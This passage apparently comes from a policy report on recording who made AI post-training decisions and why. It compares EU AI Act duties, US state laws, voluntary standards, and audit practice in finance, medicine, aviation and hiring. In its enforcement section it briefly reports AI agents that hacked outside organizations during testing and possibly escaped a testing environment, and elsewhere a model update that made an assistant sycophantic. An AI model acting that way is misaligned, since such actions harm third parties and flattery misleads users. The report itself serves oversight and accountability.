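The form specifies who may see each item. The training process and decision rationale are for the AI Office and national authorities, and national authorities must request them through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The public has no right to see the form. Companies that build products on the model don't automatically receive the rationale either, even if an update makes their product start flattering customers. They can ask for further information they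 need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to provide it.

Bristows lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that had signed the code or said they would. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that they do.

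### Specs, prompts and responsibility for risk

The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, a group that includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It covers two of the documents that Annex XI leaves out. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report. As Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, explains, the report has to describe how the company intends the model to behave. It must give:

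- the principles that the model should follow
- how the model should prioritize different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt

The code doesn't specify how detailed the principles must be, or which prompt to include when a model has several. Chan argues that both depend on the report's purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards match the risks. He concludes that companies should submit the prompts for all their own products that use the model. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, had an instruction about non-partisan answers that its API prompt lacked, so submitting only one of them would have given the regulator incomplete information.

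By the same reasoning, companies need to describe only the principles, and the conflicts between them, that significantly affect systemic risk. Describing every conflict would take a lot of work, since even 30 principles form 435 pairs that could conflict. But this limit also excludes much of what an auditor might need to trace. For example, the report must include a rule about weapons but not a reward that causes goblin metaphors. It would include our developer's warmth rule only if flattery could contribute to large-scale manipulation. Chan's brief is one researcher's interpretation, and the AI Office may read the code differently.

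He also suggests that the AI Office look for omissions by comparing the spec with the company's advertisements and evaluations. If a company tests its model for sycophancy, it presumably intends the model not to be sycophantic, so the office would have reason to ask why the spec has no such principle. The office could also compare the submitted prompts with those that outsiders have extracted from the products.

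The chapter also comes closest to requiring owners. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), companies must define who is responsible for managing systemic risks at every level of the organization, including the management board's supervisory duties. The firm warns that these rules may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility.

One person can be responsible for a risk and another for the decisions that affect it. At our developer, an executive might be responsible for the risk of manipulation without having heard of the user-approval reward, whose weight the research lead chose. An auditor who knew only the executive's name would still have to find the research lead.

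Signatories must document how they carry out the chapter and keep those records for at least ten years. The records include the key decisions in assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a decision to launch despite such a risk should leave some evidence.

After a serious incident, such as a death or a major cybersecurity breach, a company has to do something close to a full trace. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version* explains that the company's reports must include a timeline, the root causes and the corrective actions, with a final report within 60 days. That is long enough to search a well-kept log and perhaps repeat a few training runs, but reconstructing a year of decisions from chat messages in that time would be difficult.

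### What Article 12 logs contain

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or built into certain regulated products, so an ordinary chatbot doesn't automatically qualify.

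Such a log might show that version 4.2 of a hiring assistant gave a candidate a low score at 10:14 on a Tuesday, but it wouldn't normally show why that version scores confident applicants higher or who approved the training data that caused this.

Engineers can read the article more broadly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers so that a team can reconstruct how it produced a model. Those identifiers would be very useful to an auditor, but the institute also states that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs, which contain inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, are insufficient even for monitoring how people use a system, because they miss failures that come from unclear roles or poor delegation between people and AI.

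Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to identify individuals in one situation. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the log must identify the people who verified the results. It does not have to identify whoever decided how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* gives six months as the minimum retention period for a high-risk AI system's logs. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires it to include key design choices, the reasons for them and decisions about certain trade-offs. Nine years later, an auditor could therefore find the reasons for a design but no record of what the system did on the day somebody complained about. Disputes often take longer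 than six months to begin. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents sued 15 months after the first Model Spec revision they object to. ChatGPT may not be a high-risk system, but a similar case about a hiring tool could easily arise after its logs were gone.

None of these rules for high-risk systems is in force yet. The logging requirement starts on December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028, for the regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, extended the deadlines to these dates, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

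The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This should make it easier to trace the source of a warm answer, for example, because a single regulator can now ask about both the model's reward signals and the product's system prompt.

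### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

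Models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. GPT-4o is one of them, so the law could not yet compel OpenAI to produce this documentation about the update that made the model sycophantic.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Such requests may come before a formal investigation. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help with decisions that nobody logged, because an employee who took part in one can now report it.

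The most prominent inquiry concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organizations during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the inquiry had raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The answer also matters for records, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer might therefore have no duty under Article 53 to document the rewards used to train an unreleased model, even if that model writes training data for another model that the developer later sells.

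By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The reported questions do not include who had approved the training or test settings involved. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, which would be easier with logs that have outside timestamps.

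The Commission can also order a company to preserve documents. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized images of real people, the Commission told X to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of the year. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, not the AI Act. Such an order makes deleting evidence risky, but it can't restore a prompt history that staff had already deleted or create a record of an approval that nobody wrote down.

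### Public summaries in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 53, so the main requirements come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Computing power is only a rough measure of capability, and an efficient developer could train a very capable model below the threshold.

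Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, including its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement is the nearest American equivalent to a decision record, since it pairs a change with a reason and a date. However, it applies to the risk framework and not to the spec, the rewards or the system prompt.

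Developers may redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive information from these documents, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later ask what a redacted passage contained. The law doesn't require developers to keep the internal discussion that led to the passage.

California's AB 2013 deals with training data. Developers of generative AI systems must post a summary of their datasets on their websites, including:

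- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law counts fine-tuning as training, so our developer would have to describe its warm conversations in a high-level summary. But that summary can give a dataset's size without its share of the mixture, and it can disclose the use of synthetic data without identifying the older model that wrote the examples. The law doesn't require the developer to name an owner, and it sets no retention period. xAI has challenged the law in court.

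New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, the act focuses on severe risks, so it will do little to help an auditor investigate an ordinary change in a model's tone.

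Federal agencies can ask for more through their contracts. A July 2025 executive order on ideological neutrality in the government's language models lets vendors show compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Few other American rules mention both prompts and specifications. However, the documents go to the agency that buys the model, and a vendor can disclose the current text without explaining who last changed it.

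Congress has not passed any of the three main federal proposals, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). These are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None would override stronger state laws, so California's five-year rule should survive if one passes. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn more about internal records than they could from any published summary.

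*AI System Documentation* (2024), an earlier report from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, discussed a fuller record than any of these laws requires. It drew on comments from companies and other organizations. One group of commenters wanted developers to record who was responsible for a system, including any fine-tuning. Another commenter suggested keeping everything needed to retrain a model, including the random seed. An auditor with all of these records could repeat the four training runs in the worked example.

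NTIA also agreed that developers should keep documentation throughout a system's development and use, and for some years afterwards. Commenters suggested three or seven years. The starting point of this period can matter as much as its length. If our developer releases a model in 2027 and retires it in 2035, the EU form's ten years run from release and end in 2037, two years after retirement. Under NTIA's approach, a seven-year period would start at retirement and end in 2042. Keeping records until the later date is safer when newer models are trained on a retired model's outputs.

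### Voluntary standards

Researchers proposed ways to document AI systems well before legislators did. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones for electronic components, describing why and how people made it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents on a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Developers now publish much longer versions of model cards, often called system cards, when they release a model. Datasheets and model cards describe a finished product and were not designed to show who approved a particular change.

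Reward Reports, which Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2022, suit post-training better. They describe what a reinforcement learning system optimizes for and the assumptions behind that choice, and developers are supposed to update them as the system changes. For our developer, the first version might explain the warmth reward, and a later one would add the user-approval reward and the flattery that followed. Few developers have published anything similar for a major language model.

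ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to the organization rather than the model. To be certified, a company must assign roles and responsibilities for AI, control its documents and have an outside auditor check its management system. The standard includes controls for recording how AI systems were designed, where data came from and what happened during operation, but the company decides which controls apply to it and how long to keep the records. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for AI governance, but it is only weak evidence that the company recorded who changed a reward weight.

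The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been drafting material for a standard on documenting models and datasets, and intends to pass this material on to standards bodies. The standard would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose publicly. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. A company with excellent confidential records could still score badly, so an auditor who sees a low score should ask for the records rather than assume they don't exist.

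### The rules compared

| Instrument | What it covers | Reasons | Owner | Who may see it | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Training methods, data and what the model optimizes for; no mention of rater guidelines, specs or prompts | Yes, for key choices | No | EU and national authorities, on request | No period in either text |
| Model Documentation Form | Summary of much the same information | Yes, in about 200 words | No | As above; some items also go to companies that build on the model | 10 years from release |
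| Safety and Security chapter | Spec and system prompt, for models with systemic risk | Yes, for decisions about those risks | For risks, not for each decision | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | 10 years from release |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events during the use of high-risk systems, from late 2027 | No | Only people who verify biometric results | Provider; authorities on request | 6 months |
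| California SB 53 | Risk framework and a report at release | Yes, for changes to the framework | No | Public, with redactions | 5 years for redacted information |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data, including fine-tuning data | In part: the purpose of the data and of any cleaning | No | Public | None |
| 2025 federal procurement order | Prompts, specs or evaluations, if the vendor chooses to disclose them | No | No | The agency that buys the model | None |
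| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the company's chosen controls cover | Depends on the controls | Roles, not individual decisions | The company and its certifier | The company decides |

### Why a snapshot cannot replace a log

Most of these documents describe a model at one moment, usually its release. The EU requires companies to update theirs, and the European Commission's *Recital 71* calls for high-risk systems to have current documentation and automatic logs of events. Even regularly updated documents leave out much of what an auditor needs to trace a model's behavior, because that behavior can change several times between updates.

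Anthropic's length limits were part of Claude Code's system prompt for four days in April 2026. If a developer took a snapshot of its prompts at one random moment in every six months (about 182 days), it would have roughly a 2% chance (4 ÷ 182) of capturing a four-day change. For the old instructions active in Grok for 16 hours, the chance would be about 0.4%. The snapshots before and after such a change could be identical, and an auditor comparing them would conclude that nothing had happened.

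Snapshots also omit any settings tried between them. Our developer might raise its warmth weight from 0.20 to 0.30, find that the assistant flatters people, and settle on 0.25. Snapshots taken before and after would show only the increase from 0.20 to 0.25. A log would also show that the staff had seen the flattery at 0.30 and knew about the risk when they chose 0.25, which matters if the assistant later flatters users anyway.

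Hindsight can also distort a decision rationale written just before release, when its author may honestly describe a lucky guess as a plan.

Regulators and customers still need snapshots, since few of them want to read thousands of log entries. Our developer could produce one from its log by listing each setting in force on the release date with the number of the log entry that records the decision. The Model Documentation Form would stay short, and an authorized auditor who doubted a sentence in it could look up the decision, the evidence and the owner.

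## What audits in other industries show

For decades, accountants, drug companies and aircraft makers have kept records for outside inspectors. Their experience suggests which rules AI developers could borrow and what tends to happen when a record is false or missing.

### Financial audits and the outsider test

An accounting firm that audits a US public company keeps working papers that show how it reached its conclusions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for these papers, and its inspectors read samples of them. Congress created the board in 2002, after staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed documents about their client Enron.

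PCAOB's *AS 1215*, whose latest version takes effect on December 15, 2026, requires audit records that let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Initials on a checklist aren't enough without supporting documents, according to PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, which explains the board's reasons for the original rule.

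Several of the other requirements would suit decision records:

- Auditors must keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions, and team members who disagree with a conclusion should document it.
- If the papers don't show that the auditors did a piece of work, a spoken explanation can't prove it by itself.
- Auditors must complete the file within 14 days of releasing their report. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the Federal Register.
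- After that, nobody may delete anything. Anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason.
- The firm must keep the file for seven years.

Our imaginary developer could run the same test on its own records. It would give an experienced post-training engineer from another company the record of one decision and its linked files, but no access to the staff. She would try to write down what changed, why, on what evidence, who made the change, who approved it and when. An entry such as "Raised warmth to 0.3, as discussed" would fail because she couldn't tell who discussed it or what they said. It would fail even if the research lead could explain everything in an interview.

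The engineer can check a random sample of records instead of reading them all. If 10% of all records would fail, the chance that 30 random ones all pass is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. After 30 passes, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than one record in ten would fail. Being equally confident that fewer than one in a hundred would fail takes about 300 passes. The sample comes from the log, so this test can't find decisions that nobody logged.

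Some evidence suggests that inspections improve financial audits. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that didn't let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect them. Auditors whom the board could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and gave more warnings that a client might fail. Both groups had to follow the board's documentation rules, so the difference probably came from the prospect of an inspection rather than the paperwork. However, countries that refused inspections may also have differed in other ways.

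Inspections also give people a reason to alter records. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Auditing Cycle* (2016) describes an alert that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board issued that April about auditors improperly altering documents in connection with inspections. That December, the board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million in a case involving altered working papers and false testimony. Timestamps from an outside party on the original papers would have exposed the alterations.

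The outsider test works well for post-training, with one limitation. Accountants have detailed rules on how a company should report its revenue, so an outsider who understands the papers can often tell whether the conclusion was right. No such rules exist for how warm an assistant should be, so the engineer could understand the decision to raise the warmth weight but would have no agreed standard for judging it.

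### Audit trails in medicine

Drug laboratories have a rule much closer to the tamper-evident log. Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations, which dates from 1997, sets conditions for the electronic records that companies keep under the agency's rules. It requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). A change must not hide the earlier information. Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and let the agency copy it (FindLaw).

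If a technician measures a tablet at 94% of its labeled strength and later changes the figure to 96%, an inspector should be able to see both numbers and when each was entered. The computer creates the trail, so the technician can't leave out the first measurement. Our developer's software could do the same when someone changes a reward weight from 0.30 to 0.25. But the audit-trail paragraph doesn't require a reason for the change, so a developer that copied it exactly would have no record of why the weight was lowered.

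According to FDA guidance, companies were concerned that some readings of Part 11, including its rules on audit trails, would raise costs and discourage innovation without significantly benefiting public health. In 2003 the agency decided not to normally enforce the audit-trail rules on their own, although companies still had to meet other rules on accurate records. It advised them to consider the risk each record posed to product quality and safety. A developer could similarly log every configuration change automatically but ask people for written reasons only when a change might affect the model's behavior.

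False dates were central to the US case against Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. Drug companies test stored samples at set intervals to find out how long a medicine remains effective. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary admitted giving the Food and Drug Administration false dates for some of these tests. Staff had run them weeks or months late, and sometimes ran tests that should have been months apart within a few days or on the same day. The subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, which also covered poor manufacturing, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million to settle the criminal and civil cases.

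A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, had reported the company. The dates became strong evidence once investigators knew where to look, but the rule on audit trails did not expose the fraud by itself. A developer could do something similar by running its May and June flattery tests on the same afternoon in June and backdating the May tests. Nightly anchors would expose the false date, but only if an auditor checked them.

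### Design records for medical devices

Medical device makers also have to document how they designed a product. Until February 2, 2026, the US quality regulation required a design history file for each type of device. It now incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard that similarly requires a "design and development file". Manufacturers must keep records of the design and of later changes, and they must review and approve each change before making it. They also need a way to trace each part of the finished design back to a requirement.

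For an insulin pump, the requirement might be that the alarm can wake a sleeping patient. The file would connect this requirement to a minimum loudness, the choice of speaker and the test results. The record of each design review must include the date and the participants. Our developer could similarly connect its spec's clause on warmth to the rater guideline, the grader prompt and the flattery test. An auditor would then notice that the spec's limit on excessive praise is missing from the rater guideline.

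This chain is easier to check for a pump than for an assistant, because two people with a sound meter will get nearly the same reading, while two raters may disagree about what counts as a warm reply. Device makers also change their designs much less often than product teams edit system prompts.

The new regulation gives inspectors access to companies' internal audit reports, which they generally couldn't see under the old one. Inspectors can now compare what internal auditors found with what the company did about it. But internal auditors may write more cautiously if they expect a regulator to read their work.

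### The door plug that nobody opened

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where an exit door could go. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, determined that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the airplane. Its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), reconstructs how that happened.

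Boeing workers had opened the door plug in September 2023 so that a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace five faulty rivets next to it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which lists the steps for restoring the parts and the inspections needed afterwards. Boeing and the investigators searched for one but did not find it.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Boeing staff found the faulty rivets | Defect report |
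| September 6 | A Spirit contractor marked them as replaced, but Boeing inspectors found them "just painted over" | Both entries |
| September 17 | Managers discussed opening the plug | Message: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first" |
| September 18 | Somebody opened the plug | Message: "door is being opened by mechanic" |
| September 19 | Somebody closed it without the bolts | Photograph in a text message |
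| September 20 | An inspector gave final approval for the job that included the rivets | Sign-off |

The September 18 message gives the time and the action but identifies the person only as a mechanic. Investigators collected statements from the door team and many other workers, and interviewed 17 people from Boeing's 737 production line. Nobody said they knew who had opened the plug, who had closed it or why there was no removal record.

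Other evidence couldn't show who closed the plug. Boeing kept its security video for 30 days, and the accident happened 108 days after the plug was closed. Badge records showed that the door manager and four members of his team were at the airplane on the morning of September 18, but employees didn't usually log their entry to their normal work areas, so others could have been there too. A Boeing executive told reporters in June 2024 that the crew responsible for moving airplanes had closed the plug. At a hearing in August, she agreed that the interviews hadn't identified who did it.

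Investigators could still explain the accident itself. The bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused if they had been in place when the plug moved, and faint outlines showed that washers had once been there. The auditor in the worked example was in a similar position when the approval record was missing.

But because the names were missing, the NTSB couldn't determine whether the workers had enough training to understand why the removal record mattered. A worker who never learned the rule needs a different remedy from one who ignores it. The board used broader evidence to recommend better training and clearer instructions. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long, with more exceptions than directions on when to write a record, and staff had struggled to follow them for at least ten years.

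Boeing did find documents for 62 earlier openings or removals of such plugs, on 28 airplanes, so some staff knew the procedure. The most experienced member of the door team, who usually did this work and said he wrote a removal record each time, was on leave on September 18 and 19. But a search for removal records can't show how many plugs workers opened without writing one.

For an AI developer, the two inspections are the most useful part of the case. Early in September, Boeing inspectors compared the contractor's entry with the rivets and found the entry was false. According to Spirit, the contractor had confused the airplane with another. On September 20, the inspector who gave final approval didn't look at the airplane and checked only that all the steps on the list had been signed for. They had, but closing the plug wasn't on the list. An auditor who checks only that every launch has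 an approval, and never compares the approvals with the files on the production servers, can miss problems in the same way.

NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* also faults the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its process for removing parts. After the accident, Boeing revised its instructions and allowed only employees with new training to start a removal record. This may improve the records, but it could also leave an untrained worker unable to write one when it is needed. A more dependable fix is a new plug design that would stop workers from installing the interior panels until extra retaining devices are engaged. A release system applies the same idea to software if it blocks the deployment of any model without a matching approval.

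### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation also has a way to learn about mistakes that people would otherwise hide. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, so the agency that punishes violations doesn't receive the original reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their license for it, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

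This approach gives up blame so that people will report mistakes candidly. A mechanic who remembered in September that he had opened a door plug without a removal record could have reported it with little fear of an FAA penalty. After the accident, the US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, which gave anyone who knew what had happened more reason to stay silent. The safety board doesn't assign blame, and its report identifies the workers only by their jobs, but this couldn't protect them from prosecutors or their employer.

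NASA removes names from confidential reports, so they are little help in tracing a decision to its owner. They also can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to report it. An AI developer needs named records of its decisions, but it could apply the ten-day rule to record-keeping mistakes. Suppose an engineer at our developer realizes that she changed a reward weight without logging it. If she reports this within ten days, she adds an entry with her name and the dates of the change and the report, and the company promises not to discipline her for the delay. The research lead would still be responsible for the choice of weight.

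### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law on auditing algorithms. It covers employers that use certain automated tools in hiring and promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, they have published information about the audit, and they have given candidates certain notices.

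The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio for women is 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 warrants further investigation. The city's law requires employers to report the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents as if they were applying for jobs, about five months after enforcement began. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice. The others didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have sent notices by email. Employers also had wide discretion over whether the law applied to them. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gave the software's score more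 weight than any other factor would need an audit.

An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the study calls "null compliance." The published audits may not be typical. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with lower ratios had good reason not to publish them, since doing so could invite discrimination claims.

AI developers could create the same problem if they record only the decisions they consider significant. The EU's requirement to explain "key" design choices leaves them similar discretion. Our developer could avoid this problem by requiring an entry for every change to a reward, dataset, guideline or prompt. When the staff expect a change to have no effect on behavior, the entry would include a short signed statement saying so. If an auditor found a change with no entry, she would know that somebody had broken the rule.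 If the entry said "no effect expected" and the assistant began to flatter users, she would know whose judgment to examine.

The city did little to check the audits that employers posted. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement through June of that year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had looked at the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

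The two reviews disagree on whether DCWP could have investigated proactively. *Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints, with no power for the department to start its own investigations. The Comptroller found that the law permits proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP answered that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt report that it fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about.

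This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. The firm advises companies to decide now which records they would preserve in an investigation.

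But even perfect compliance would not let an auditor trace a tool's behavior to the people responsible for it, because the audits measure the tool's results and nobody has to record who chose its training data or set the score that a candidate needs. The employer usually rents the tool from a vendor, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data. Companies that build products on someone else's language model have the same problem.

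### Platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors much better access. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They have to give auditors access to relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. They must also assess the risks their services pose, including those from their recommendation algorithms, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

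The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. A similar rule would be useful for decision records because it would keep each finding together with the company's answer. The platform must later publish the audit report and its response, though it can remove confidential information.

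The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and it is hard to identify anything they changed. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks and for failures in its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But the Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit. The fine is evidence that a regulator with its own powers can enforce the law, but not much evidence about whether the audits help.

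The risk assessments are also general. A platform could document the risk that its recommendations promote harmful videos without saying who decided how much weight to give viewing time. The rules on access would be easier to apply to post-training than the contents of the reports would be.

### Who pays the auditor, and what a failure costs

The New York and EU laws both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but a second body inspects those auditors' work.

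| | Who checks | Who pays | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audits | An accounting firm, which the PCAOB inspects | The company pays the firm; fees on companies and brokers fund the board | Fines and bans; prison for destroying records to obstruct an investigation |
| US medicines and devices | FDA inspectors | The government, partly from industry fees | Seizures, import bans, prosecution |
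| US aircraft manufacturing | FAA inspectors; the safety board after an accident | The government | The FAA can impose fines or limit production; the safety board can only recommend |
| Large platforms in the EU | An outside auditor and the European Commission | The platform pays the auditor | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York hiring tools | An outside auditor and DCWP | The employer pays the auditor | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |

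Both the EU and the United States restrict what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit. A firm that audits a platform under the Digital Services Act can't have sold it related services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. These rules reduce the temptation to please a client, but the client can still hire a different auditor next time. Government inspectors don't depend on the company for their next contract, though the door-plug case shows that independence doesn't guarantee effective inspections.

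AI audits are currently more like the New York system than the financial one, because developers negotiate each auditor's access and can influence what the auditor publishes. Applying the outsider test to the auditors too would improve them. If an auditor reports that a developer's decision records are complete, a second reviewer should be able to see from the working papers which records the auditor sampled, what was missing and who at the developer asked for changes to the report.

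Penalties also matter. *Null Compliance* calculates that a single continuing violation of New York's law could cost at most $547,500 a year. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in about half an hour. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would cost the same company $300 million. But if the chance that anyone will discover a missing record and impose that fine is only one in 50, the expected cost falls to $6 million. Doubling either the fine or the chance of discovery would raise the expected cost to $12 million, but a regulator could double the chance of discovery by inspecting more often, without waiting for a new law.

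## Trade secrets, liability and other objections

Developers also have reasons not to write their decisions down. Most concern who might read the records later, such as a rival, a plaintiff's lawyer or a hacker.

### What a rival could copy

Suppose our imaginary developer finds its three reward weights by running 40 trials at $50,000 each. The search costs $2 million, but a competitor could copy the weights from a leaked page in seconds. A competitor could just as easily copy a data mixture, or rater guidelines that took a year of questions from raters to get right. Decision records are more sensitive than configuration files, which show only the settings the developer kept. The records also show which settings failed and why, so a competitor could skip most of the 40 trials.

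Companies may spend less on making discoveries they can't protect. This is a central argument of xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing against AB 2013, the California law that requires public summaries of training data. The filing says that fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pre-training datasets but higher in quality, and that building them takes more human work. If so, post-training records could contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets.

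Under both California and federal law, a trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken steps to keep it secret. A new combination of public information can qualify, so a mixture of datasets could be a trade secret even if anyone can download each one.

A developer can apply this test to each field of a record separately.

| Record | Likely gain to a rival | Reason |
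|---|---|---|
| Names, roles and approval dates | Little | They might help a recruiter |
| Spec and system prompt | Little | Some companies already publish them |
| Purpose of a reward signal | Some | It shows what the developer wants, but not how to get it |
| Reward weights | Some alone, much with the reward models | The same weight has a different effect on another model's scores |
| Rater guidelines | Much | A rival could give them to its own raters |
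| Data mixture and sources | Much | A rival could collect whatever it lacks |
| Rejected options and failed trials | Much | They save a rival the cost of repeating them |
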